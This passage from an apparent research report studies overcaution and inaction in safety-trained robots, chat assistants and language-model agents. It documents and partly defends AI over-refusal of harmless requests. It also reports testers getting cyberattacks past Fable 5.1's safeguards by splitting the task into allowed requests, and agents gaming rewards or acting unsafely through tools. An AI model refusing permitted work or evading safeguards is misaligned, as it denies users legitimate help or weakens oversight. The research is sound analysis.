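The main objection to shaping is that the designer has to know what progress looks like. For the sponge-carrying arm, an obvious measure is the straight-line distance to the basket. But if an obstacle is in the way, the arm earns credit for moving right up to it and may lose some of that credit at the start of a detour. If the arm keeps the credit from failed attempts, stopping at the obstacle can become the best behaviour it finds. The length of the shortest safe path would be a better measure, but calculating it requires a map and a route planner, which together already solve much of the problem.

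Rewarding subgoals requires less knowledge from the designer. Ng and colleagues describe potentials based on subgoals as well as on distance, and a designer could give the arm credit for grasping the sponge and for carrying it past the obstacle. The designer would need to know the order of the stages but not the exact movements. The arm would still have to learn each stage by exploration.

Rewarding progress also does not always prevent passivity. Wagner and colleagues' constrained learners avoided the goal despite a dense reward, because their algorithms prioritized safety. In such cases, a more generous task reward may make little difference, and the designer has to change how the algorithm handles safety.

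Finally, shaping can hide failure. After Tetteh and Fleming added a shaping bonus, their racing cars had returns of about 64, which the bonus alone could account for. With potential-based shaping, a failed attempt loses the shaping reward it earned, so the total return still reflects the task. Designers who use any other kind need to measure task success separately.

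## Experiments that tell the four explanations apart

A hovering robot looks the same whichever explanation is right. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change one part of the training and keep the rest fixed. The table gives the predictions for a robot whose failure has a single cause.

| Change | Strict enforcement | Over-restrictive filter | Missing examples | Badly designed reward |
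|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen the filter | Learns, with more violations | Learns, with no more violations | Still fails | Still fails |
| Make the reward dense | Still stalls near danger | Still stalls at the blocked route | May learn, since progress now earns reward | Learns |
| Add demonstrations | Stalls where the filter intervenes | Still stalls at the blocked route | Learns | May learn at first, then stop moving again |
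| Remove the penalty | Still stalls near danger | Still stalls at the blocked route | Wanders without succeeding | Moves more, and learns if success is within reach |

Real failures often have several causes. In the corridor of ten cells, the filtered learner almost never succeeded, and either a looser filter or suitable demonstrations would have made success far more likely. So the success of one remedy is weak evidence about the cause. Experiments that test two changes separately and together give better evidence, but few use a sparse reward.

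### Fifty moving obstacles

In *Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments*, Chen and Liu (2023) observed that filtered learning is often inefficient when rewards are sparse, and tested three remedies. A journal accepted their paper in December 2021, almost four years before Oh and colleagues published their theorem about perfect filters.

A simulated vehicle starts at the bottom of a field and has to reach the top, with 50 moving obstacles in between. The reward is positive at the goal, negative for a collision and zero otherwise. The obstacles cannot reach the very bottom, so a vehicle that stays there scores zero. The published averages are consistent with 2,000 points for the goal and −500 for a collision.

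The filter, called the safe set algorithm, computes a danger index for each obstacle:

$$\psi = d_{\min}^2 - d^2 - k\,\dot d.$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $\dot d$ is the rate at which that distance changes, $d_{\min}$ is the required safety distance and $k$ is a constant. The index $\psi$ rises as the obstacle gets closer or approaches faster. When $\psi$ is positive, the filter selects the acceleration nearest to the proposed one that satisfies $\dot\psi \le -\eta\psi$, where $\eta$ sets how quickly the index must fall.

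The table shows averages over ten training runs. The success and collision rates come from runs of 50 attempts. The last column shows how many attempts each version needed, in longer runs, before its average reward over 20 attempts reached 1,900.

| Version | Success | Collision | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2% | 31.7% | Not reached in 1,000 |
| Novelty bonus, no filter | 5.2% | 47.8% | Not reached in 1,000 |
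| Filter | 50.2% | 0.8% | 254 |
| Adaptive filter | 68.6% | 1.4% | 245 |
| Filter and novelty bonus | 71.4% | 1.4% | 23 |
| Filter, with its actions as demonstrations | 89.8% | 0.8% | 26 |
| Filter and override penalty | 43.8% | 1.0% | 331 |

After repeated collisions, the vehicle trained without a filter became passive and settled at the bottom, where nothing could hit it. Its average reward was −118.6, so staying put was better than what it had been doing. The filter nearly eliminated collisions and raised the average reward to 1,000, which counts against the claim that strict enforcement causes inaction. But in 49% of attempts, the vehicle with the filter neither reached the goal nor collided. In one of these attempts, obstacles pushed it back and it stayed at the bottom to avoid them.

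The adaptive filter mainly changes the replacement action. It predicts where nearby obstacles will be, finds the direction that keeps the vehicle furthest from them and favours corrections in that direction. In one test with the same dangerous obstacle, the ordinary filter sent the vehicle back down, while the adaptive one sent it up towards the goal. Success rose by 18 percentage points, so poor replacement actions caused part of the performance loss from filtering.

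The novelty bonus is extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states. One neural network learns to predict the output of another, and the bonus is the first network's prediction error, which tends to be largest in states the vehicle has seldom visited. The bonus raised success by 21 points with the filter but only 3 points without it, because an unfiltered vehicle that explores more also crashes more. With the filter, the bonus also cut the number of attempts needed from 254 to 23. Since the bonus carries no information about where the goal is, the filtered learner's main problem was probably that it had stopped exploring. But a different kind of exploration, adding random noise to the policy's weights, lowered the filtered learner's success to 40.4%.

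The demonstrations were the filter's corrected actions, which the learner stored and trained on alongside its own experience. They show how to avoid obstacles and were not selected for reaching the goal. The improvement is therefore better evidence that action aliasing had slowed learning than that the learner lacked examples of success. Chen and Liu similarly blame the mismatch between the actions the policy proposes and those the vehicle executes. Success was lower when an override penalty discouraged this mismatch than with the filter alone.

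Gadipudi and colleagues later pointed out that a policy that only copies a filtered controller cannot outperform it. When they gave the task reward more weight relative to imitation, the share of goals reached rose from 93.2% to as much as 97.9%. The robots still had no collisions in their training setting, but collisions increased in tests with 16 robots instead of three.

Chen and Liu also tried control barrier functions with two measures of danger. A simple linear measure gave 74.6% success and 3.6% collisions, while the safe set algorithm's own index gave 52.8% success and 1.8% collisions. The cruder measure led to more of both, as the strict-enforcement explanation predicts. Over-restriction may also have contributed, since the collision rates do not show how many blocked actions were safe.

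### Filters and penalties with a dense reward

All of Chen and Liu's versions used a sparse task reward. *CBF-RL* used a dense reward to test a filter and a safety penalty, separately and together. A simulated robot had to cross a field of obstacles and earned reward at every step for getting closer to the goal. The penalty applied to unsafe proposals and grew with the size of the filter's correction.

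The robot reached the goal in 51.4% of 1,000 random layouts with neither safety measure, 91.9% with the penalty alone, 98.8% with the filter alone and 99.0% with both. Neither measure made it passive, even though the penalty's coefficient was five times that of the progress reward. The robot lost 10 points if it ran out of time, so standing still lowered its total reward. Removing the filter after training lowered success to 38.7% for the robot trained with the filter alone, but only to 92.7% for the one trained with both.

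Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the override penalty much more widely. Their simulated drone followed a figure of eight and earned up to one point per step, depending on how close it stayed to a moving reference point. With penalty weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, the average returns were 212.6, 214.1, 210.7 and 202.4 out of 250. Increasing the penalty a thousandfold reduced the return by about 5%. A drone that stops moving falls behind the reference point and loses reward at once, so stopping is a poor way to avoid the penalty.

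These results suggest that a penalty is much more dangerous when the task reward is sparse, but they do not rule out over-restriction. On a cart-and-pole task, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* removed a training term that keeps its filter from restricting the controller unnecessarily. The filter still worked, but the controller performed worse.

### The touchdown game

A sparse task reward and a strict filter can also produce skilled play. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, published in September 2026, two four-legged robots compete on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. The first to cross the other's touchdown line earns +1, and its opponent gets −1. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

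Training has two stages. In the first, a safety policy learns to protect the robot from an opponent trying to make it fail. In the second, the task policy learns to play with the resulting filter in place, and the filter stays on during matches. The task policy receives no penalty when the filter overrides it. It also receives a dense reward for locomotion, which the designers phase out after 1,000 of the 5,000 training iterations.

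The table compares this method with four others that train without the filter. Each of the four also played with the filter added after training, which makes eight baselines. Every version played 31,200 simulated games. The safe share is the proportion of games in which the robot broke no safety rule.

| Training method | Wins, no filter | Safe share, no filter | Wins, filter | Safe share, filter |
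|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train with the filter | – | – | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| End the attempt at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| Adjustable penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |

With the filter on, the fixed-penalty robot was about as safe as the one that had trained with the filter, but its win rate was 23 percentage points lower. Both used the same filter, so its permissiveness cannot explain the gap. The baselines had not learned to work with the filter and kept proposing actions that it blocked. Adding the filter did more harm in a second game, in which one robot attacked and the other defended. It reduced the win rate of the method that ends an attempt when a violation occurs from 68.1% to 46.0%.

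Zhang and colleagues also found that a new policy trained through their finished, fixed filter performed about as well as one that had learned together with the filter.

The touchdown result does not show that a sparse reward is enough by itself, because every run of the method included the early locomotion reward. Training also favoured past opponents that the robot beat about half the time, so it had a steady mix of wins and losses to learn from. An arm alone with a sponge does not have this mix.

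In tests on a real robot, a human opponent played ten rounds against each method in each role. The robot trained with the filter scored in 70% of its attacks and stopped the human in 70% of its defences, and it stayed safe in 80% and 90% of those rounds, respectively. The best baseline succeeded in 50% of its attacks and 60% of its defences. With only ten rounds per role, that gap is too small to be conclusive. The CPO robot had no violations as a defender, but it moved passively across the field and never stopped the human. As an attacker, it broke a safety rule in every round.

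### Penalties on an easy map and a hard one

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse reward of one point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The agent crosses a grid of 43 by 43 cells. A forbidden zone forces it to take a long detour, and pedestrians make the shortest route unsafe in about half of the attempts. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, commits a violation or has taken 800 steps.

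PPO, choosing one step at a time, never learned to reach the goal in 500,000 training steps, with or without a shield that checked the next step. Both versions had few violations. The shield cannot have caused the failure, because PPO also failed without it.

Ascari and colleagues then gave the learner four options, ready-made behaviours that last several steps. Each option takes the agent to the next intersection in a given direction, so the agent needs far fewer correct choices to reach the goal. With options and no safety mechanism, PPO solved the task but had many violations. When they added a penalty for each violation, the average return was zero at all six penalty sizes, from 0.1 to 1. We can't tell from a return of zero whether the agent stood still or wandered.

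The same penalties did not stop the agent from learning on a smaller map of 23 by 23 cells, where returns were between 0.68 and 0.72. This fits the corridor calculation, in which a penalty favours inaction only if success is rare enough. But the comparison is not a clean test, because the smaller map also had no forbidden zone and sometimes forced the agent to repeat its last move.

On the large map, an adjustable penalty produced the same trade-off between avoiding violations and succeeding. With a violation budget of zero and slow adjustment, the average return was 0.607 and the agent committed 817 violations during training. With fast adjustment, violations fell to 206 and the return fell to zero.

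Ascari and colleagues' own method shields whole options. It learns the probability that an option $o$, started in state $s$, will finish without a violation, and uses that probability to reweight the policy $\Pi$:

$$\Pi^+(o \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,o)\,\Pi(o \mid s)}{\sum_{o'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,o')\,\Pi(o' \mid s)}.$$

With safety estimates from earlier training, the agent solved the large map with almost no violations. When it learned the estimates along with the task, it still had 87% fewer violations than the unshielded learner with options. Strong safety enforcement can therefore work with a sparse reward, without demonstrations or a progress reward, if exploration is easy enough. Here the designers made exploration easy by supplying the options, which, like demonstrations, contain knowledge about how to do the task.

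### A diagnostic procedure

Designers can narrow down the cause of a robot's inaction with four checks. Two of them need no training.

**Does a random policy ever succeed through the filter?** If it fails in all of $n$ attempts, its true success rate $p$ is probably below about $3/n$, because

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \text{gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If all 10,000 attempts fail, the designers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.03%. They should then repeat the test in simulation without the filter. If the policy still fails, the learner lacks examples of success, as on Ascari and colleagues' large map. If it succeeds, the filter is at least part of the problem. If the policy does succeed with the filter on, the designers can compare its average reward from successes with its average penalty. A larger penalty suggests a badly designed reward, since standing still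 then scores better than the learner's starting behaviour.

**Does a scripted expert pass the filter?** The script has to follow a safe route, including any detour. If the expert completes the task with few overrides, the filter leaves a usable route open, and the problem is more likely to be missing examples or the reward. If the filter stops the expert, the designers can rerun it in simulation with the filter off. If it then completes the task without a violation, the filter is over-restrictive because it blocks safe actions. If even a good expert cannot finish without a violation, the task may conflict with the safety rule. This favours the strict-enforcement explanation, and only a different rule or task will help.

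**How far do executed actions differ from proposed ones?** A useful measure is the average size of the correction in the states where the robot stops:

$$\Delta(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\,\lVert a - \phi(s,a)\rVert.$$

An average over the whole attempt can hide one blocked passage. If $\Delta$ is large, the policy is still proposing movement and the filter is restricting it. This points to strict enforcement if the blocked actions are dangerous and to over-restriction if they are safe. If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the policy is proposing to stay still, which points to the reward or to a learning algorithm that prioritizes safety. Corrections that shrink during training while success stays at zero are a sign of the inaction trap.

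**Does a dense reward fix learning under the same filter?** The reward should measure progress along a safe route, and the designers should count completed tasks rather than rely on the return. If the robot now learns, the filter was not the main obstacle. The original failure could have come from a lack of successful examples or from a badly designed reward. To separate these, the designers can restore the sparse reward without any penalties. If the robot then learns, the penalties were at fault. If it still fails but learns once it has demonstrations, it lacked examples of success. If the robot fails even with the dense reward, the filter is a likely cause, but the designers should also try another learning algorithm, since Wagner and colleagues' constrained learners were passive without any filter.

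## Over-refusal in chat assistants

Like the hovering arm, a chat assistant that refuses a harmless request breaks no safety rule but does not do its job. The arm fails because it never finds its reward, whereas an assistant usually refuses because its developers trained it to refuse harmful requests and it applies that training too widely. The assistant can usually do the task it refuses, while the arm has never learned to deliver the sponge.

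*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example from Llama 2, an older Meta model. When a user asked how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, the model replied that it could not explain how to harm any living being, "including a Python process".

### How safety training produces over-refusal

A language model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict large amounts of text. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, which include refusals of harmful requests. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Both methods provide a training signal from the start, so the model does not have to find a rare success by chance.

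An example of a refusal doesn't show which part of the request justified it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. The deception is the reason to refuse, but training can also link refusal to harmless elements of the request, such as the phrase "Can you help me" and the task of creating a video. The paper calls these elements refusal triggers.

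A simple count shows how this happens. Suppose a model relied on a single cue $c$, such as the phrase "create a video". The best estimate it could make from its training examples would be

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid c) = \frac{N_{\text{refused}}(c)}{N_{\text{refused}}(c) + N_{\text{answered}}(c)},$$

where each $N$ counts the examples that contain the cue. If the phrase occurs in 50 refused requests and no answered ones, the estimate is 1. Adding 22,000 answered requests on other subjects leaves it at 1. Adding just 50 answered requests that contain the phrase lowers it to 0.5, and the model then has to use the rest of the request to decide. Real models combine many cues, but the same logic applies.

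To test the explanation, Xue and colleagues took harmful requests from a training set and had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had lost most of its tendency to refuse. It refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before this training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When the training also included general harmless examples, with four times the weight of the refusals, it still refused 71%.

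Refusals became less common as the wording moved further from the original. The model refused 96% of the loosest rewrites after training on refusals alone, and 45% after training that included the general examples. This supports the explanation based on surface cues, but those cues do not account for all the refusals. In a further test with about 22,000 general harmless examples, the model refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, none of which it had refused before. Maths problems have little in common with requests for help with burglary, so the model had probably also learned a general tendency to refuse.

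Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained a simple classifier to tell malicious requests from ordinary ones using the internal activations of three models. The classifier did this accurately, but when given harmless requests of the kind that models often refuse, it classified most of them as malicious. Training a model to refuse malicious requests therefore tends to make it refuse these as well. The result suggests that the models had not separated the two internally, although some overlap is not surprising because the harmless requests came from a test set designed to look harmful.

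### How common over-refusal is

In May 2026, Hasan and Biswas published an audit of 21 models with downloadable weights, most of them well behind current models. The table shows results for five of them on OR-Bench, a large test made up mainly of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
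| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.8% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of giving harmful answers to harmful ones was −0.03, so a high refusal rate does not show that a model is safe. Airavata refused more harmless requests than any other model but still gave harmful answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 did well on both measures.

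Despite the missing correlation, reducing one error may still affect the other. The models differ in many ways besides how cautious they are, and the measure of harmful answers was unreliable. Hasan and Biswas had two other models grade the responses. The graders' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99, but for harmful answers the correlation was only 0.36.

The rate also depends heavily on the test. Llama 3 8B refused 11% of the harmless requests in this audit, but *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 67% for the same model on OR-Bench, probably because it used the benchmark's harder subset. Refusals can cluster around particular subjects. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and the older Llama 3 refused a message in which a user simply expressed pride in being Jewish.

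Developers report much lower rates for their newest assistants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published with the model on 1 September, covers harmless requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested each model through its programming interface (API) without any standing instructions, and on its website, claude.ai, where such instructions include safety guidance.

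| Model | Harmless refused, API | Harmless refused, claude.ai | Harmful handled safely, API | Harmful handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

All four models were safer on claude.ai but also refused more harmless requests there. This trade-off between safety and over-refusal appears when the same model runs with different instructions, but not when different models are compared. The trade-off was favourable for Fable 5.1, whose failures on harmful requests fell from 5.33% to 0.47% while over-refusal rose by about a third of a percentage point.

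These figures leave out refusals caused by Fable 5.1's separate classifiers, which Anthropic switched off for the tests in the table. The classifiers block risky exchanges about cybersecurity and biology, much as a safety filter overrides a robot's policy. According to the system card, the cybersecurity classifiers still block some harmless work, though less often than Fable 5's did at launch and more often than Opus 5's.

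OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add unnecessary, judgmental caveats. New models don't always improve on both measures, however. In cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

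Developers' tests can also miss refusals that have little to do with dangerous knowledge. A study described in ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) found that major models were likely to refuse to criticize restrictive leaders.

### Harmless examples with similar wording

If harmless cues cause refusals, developers can add training examples in which the model answers requests containing those cues. Xue and colleagues did this with their rewritten requests. The table compares 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 general ones. The first four rows show the share of harmless requests refused, and the last shows the share of harmful requests answered.

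| Test | Before training | General examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Maths problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database queries | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 17% | almost 100% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal with about a ninetieth of the data. But the model still refused more harmless requests on all four tests than it had before safety training, and it answered more harmful requests than it did after training with general examples.

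This trade-off depended on how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues used looser rewrites as the harmless examples, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 55%, while the share of harmful requests answered fell from 8% to 3.5%. Closer rewrites teach the model a finer distinction, but it sometimes mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one and answers it.

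They also tried reinforcement learning, with a rule-based reward that checked whether each response was harmful. The model then refused no maths problems with either set of examples, so safety training does not inevitably make a model refuse broadly. When trained with general examples, it still refused 98% of the harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 57% when trained with matched ones. The matched examples had a larger drawback here, since the share of harmful requests answered rose from 8% to 25%.

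All these figures come from counting refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". An evasive answer that contains none of these phrases does not count as a refusal, and any response to a harmful request that lacks them counts as a success for the attacker, even if it is useless.

### Rewards for both safety and helpfulness

The closest parallel to the inaction trap arises when reinforcement learning rewards only safety. Suppose every training request is harmful and a safe answer earns one point. A model that refuses everything gets the highest score. Now suppose half the requests are harmless, and the model earns 0.8 points for answering one of these well and nothing for refusing it. Refusing everything earns an average of 0.5 points per request, while refusing only the harmful requests and answering the rest well earns 0.9. Unlike the untrained robot, the model can already answer many harmless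 requests well, so it receives the helpfulness reward from the start of training.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) mixes harmless requests into training to reduce over-refusal, and changes how the model reasons before it answers. In tests of four open models on harmful requests, the reasoning rarely explored a harmful reading of the request, and when it did, the final answer tended to be less safe. The method rewards the model for exploring the harmful reading in its reasoning and separately for giving a safe final answer. This is meant to teach the model to work out whether a request is really harmful instead of refusing at the first sign of risk.

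Kim and Kumar had to apply the two rewards to different parts of the response. When they added the rewards together and applied the total to the whole response, harmful reasoning kept increasing and spread to harmless requests, where it made the answers less helpful. This did not happen when each part had its own reward.

They measured the trade-off by combining two rates, the share of attacks the model resisted, $d$, and the share of harmless requests it answered, $c$:

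$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2 + c^2}{2}}.$$

The paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 when training rewarded only the final answer. A 7-billion-parameter model from earlier work scored 0.909. However, this formula gives a fairly high score to a model that does well on only one of the two measures. A model that refused everything would resist every attack, so it would have $d = 1$ and $c = 0$ and still score 0.71.

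The comparison also does not show how much the helpfulness reward contributed, because the version that scored 0.892 had it too. The improvement came from the additional reward for reasoning. Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four training runs for each version, which reduces the chance that one unusually good run explains the difference.

### Changes at decoding time

Developers can also reduce over-refusal without further training, by changing how the model selects its words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. Qi and colleagues asked the model Qwen3 8B how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, and it refused. The first token of the refusal, "I", had a probability of 61%, while "Sure", a likely start to a helpful answer, had a probability of 0.41%.

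Their method runs the model twice, once normally and once with the added instruction "Please refuse to answer me!". Let $f$ be the model's raw scores for the next token in the normal run and $f_r$ its scores with the instruction. The difference shows which tokens belong to a refusal:

$$\Delta = \text{softmax}(f_r - f).$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The method then selects the next token using

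$$P_r + \alpha I \Delta,$$

where $P_r$ contains the probabilities with the instruction, $\alpha = 4.5$, and $I$ is either +1, which strengthens the refusal, or −1, which weakens it. $I$ is +1 only if both runs have the same most likely token and the normal run's probability for it is at least 90% of the other run's. The idea is that a model refuses a malicious request with or without the instruction, but is less certain about a harmless one. In the Call of Duty example, the method would weaken the refusal if the instruction raised the probability of "I" above about 68%.

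On three models, the average refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 33% to 17%, from 41% to 33% and from 15% to 8%. Refusals of malicious requests stayed above 99% on all three. An older method that always weakens refusals achieved similar reductions on two of the models, but refusals of malicious requests fell to between 91% and 95%. The test for when to intervene therefore matters as much as the intervention. However, if a model confidently refuses a harmless request, the test would cause the method to strengthen that refusal.

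Qi and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes the helpful option but fails to select it. The 0.41% probability is weak evidence for this, since a language model gives every token a nonzero probability. The drop in refusals is better evidence that the model was refusing requests it could already answer, because the method teaches it nothing new.

### When developers accept unnecessary refusals

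Anthropic and OpenAI both treat over-refusal as an error and report it next to failures on harmful requests. Anthropic's system card describes fewer false alarms as a critical advantage for people who defend computer systems, so the company recognizes that blocking their work also harms security. Zhang, Chen and colleagues add that frustrated users may turn against the values that refusals are meant to protect.

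OpenAI uses a measure called the safe completion rate, the share of responses that contain nothing its policies forbid. Instead of refusing or complying fully, a model can do well by answering a sensitive question in general terms and leaving out dangerous detail. But a refusal also counts as safe, so helpfulness needs a separate test.

Both companies also accept more refusals where they expect greater harm. OpenAI trained Astra to be able to apply stricter limits to users flagged as high-risk, and OpenAI's policies do the same on some subjects for users under 18. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, and that its classifiers will therefore keep blocking some harmless requests.

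A short calculation gives the case for this choice. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is malicious, $H$ the harm from answering a malicious request and $B$ the benefit of answering a harmless one. Refusing is better if

$$pH > (1-p)B, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If the harm is 10,000 times the benefit, the developer should refuse any request with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being malicious. That policy would be right even if nearly all the refused requests were harmless. For a question about killing a Python process, the harm is close to zero, so there is no reason to refuse.

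The LessWrong commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (June 2026) defends false alarms on more practical grounds. When Fable's classifiers block a request, Opus, a less capable model, answers instead. According to the commentary, this happens to about 5% of ordinary requests. It argues that Anthropic would not have released Fable without the classifiers, so the realistic alternative was having only Opus, rather than Fable with a 1% rate. This argument is less persuasive for refusals the model itself learned, since they may come without a replacement answer.

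Developers can reduce the harm from false alarms by checking who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes keeping strong safeguards for general users while letting organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for access to Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. This helps professionals who can prove their purpose, but not a student or hobbyist with the same question.

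The calculation also assumes that a refusal prevents the harm, which is only partly true. The company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working cyberattacks from Fable 5.1. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective, so in ten sessions the testers split the task into smaller requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, each with help from a second, less capable model. Stricter classifiers might have stopped some of these attacks, but they would also have blocked defenders who send the same requests.

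## Inaction in language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tools. It runs commands, edits files, sends emails or places phone calls, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Like the robot arm, it may have to get many steps right before it earns any reward, and a mistake can do lasting damage. It can also refuse tasks because of its earlier training as a chat assistant.

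Those refusals carry over unpredictably to tool use. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what five models wrote with what they did. The models often refused an unsafe request in text but carried it out when they had a tool for it. In the worst case, this happened for 66% of the requests refused in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the opposite problem after fine-tuning several models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless ones with ordinary answers. Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped calling tools even for harmless requests, while three other combinations of model and training method kept 95% to 99% of their harmless calls.

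### Learning from groups of attempts

Many language-model agents train without a network that estimates returns. Instead, the agent makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. In GRPO, a widely used version of this group-relative training, attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

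The advantage replaces return minus baseline in the policy-gradient update described earlier, so the policy again stays unchanged when every attempt in a group fails. The same happens when every attempt succeeds.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) measured how often every attempt in a group fails, using a chain of four file operations that the untrained model completed about 8% of the time. With GRPO, 65% of updates came from such groups, and the agent learned nothing from them. DAPO, a variant that discards such groups and samples new ones, still wasted 54% of its updates and generated 5.6 attempts for each one it used.

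A penalty can update an agent's policy even when the reward for success cannot. Suppose an agent makes four attempts to repair a program and all four fail the final test. The designers subtract 0.1 points for each destructive command. The last two columns show what changes if they also give 0.1 points for running the program's tests before editing.

| What the agent did | Reward, penalty only | Advantage | Reward, penalty and credit | Advantage |
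|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the tests, then edited the code | 0 | +0.90 | 0.1 | +1.34 |
| Ran one destructive command | −0.1 | −0.30 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| Ran two destructive commands | −0.2 | −1.51 | −0.2 | −1.34 |
| Stopped at once | 0 | +0.90 | 0 | +0.45 |

With the penalty alone, training reinforces stopping exactly as much as careful work. But careful work, unlike stopping, risks a penalty at every step, so stopping scores better over many groups. A smaller penalty would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size, so penalties of 0.01 and 10 give the same advantages. A single success does help. If the careful attempt had passed the final test and earned one point, its advantage under the penalty-only scheme would be +1.71, compared with −0.36 for the idle attempt.

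### A penalty with no reward for success

Li and Shi tested the extreme case of the inaction trap on a 30-billion-parameter model learning to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. They penalised each step the checker rejected and gave no reward for progress or finished proofs. In all three training runs, success fell to essentially zero. The model could avoid errors most easily by not attempting the proof.

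Three other versions, which gave credit for valid steps or progress and had no penalty, kept succeeding in every run. A fifth version, which combined the penalty with credit for progress, collapsed in two runs and reached perfect success in the third, so a policy can escape collapse when a positive signal is added, but does not always do so. The penalty-only version lacked both a reward for finished proofs and credit for progress, so its collapse does not show which of the two would have prevented it.

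From these and other experiments, Li and Shi derive four rules for designing penalties:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, such as deleting a database, and never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps.
2. Keep the reward for completing the task as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action the agent should have taken.
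4. Make sure the agent sometimes takes that action early in training, if necessary by adding scripted demonstrations, and that it cannot earn the credit by fooling the check.

Their own method follows all four. It uses fixed rules to check each action and assigns the penalty or credit to that action alone. It normalises these signals separately from the reward for completing the task, so that neither dominates.

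A grid-world experiment shows why the first rule matters. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained small language models to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. Each step cost one point, and reaching either the water or the goal ended the attempt. The models mistook water for the goal, and training reinforced the mistake because walking straight into the water lost fewer points than a long, unsuccessful search. Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters kept walking into the water. In one run, a model with 14 billion parameters learned to reach the goal, but in other runs models of that size did not.

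For the fourth rule, Li and Shi replaced their fixed rules with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken one. On customer-service tasks, this judge caught every violation, but about 6% of its flags were false. With the judge, the agent completed no tasks and averaged 0.94 violations per attempt, compared with 33% success and 0.38 violations under the fixed rules. The difference in success may come from a single run, because a mean of 33% over three runs, with the reported spread of 47 points, is what one complete success and two complete failures would give.

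Even a checkable rule can cause inaction. In simulated airline customer service, Li and Shi tried general rules of good conduct, such as confirming before making a change. The agent learned to avoid the risky calls and became passive within a few updates. Rules taken from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, prevented the collapse but on average did no better than rewarding the outcome alone. This is somewhat at odds with the paper's main argument, which recommends penalties for conduct that makes no difference to success. Apparently such penalties are safe only if obeying the rule doesn't keep the agent from doing the task.

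### Fewer violations without less activity

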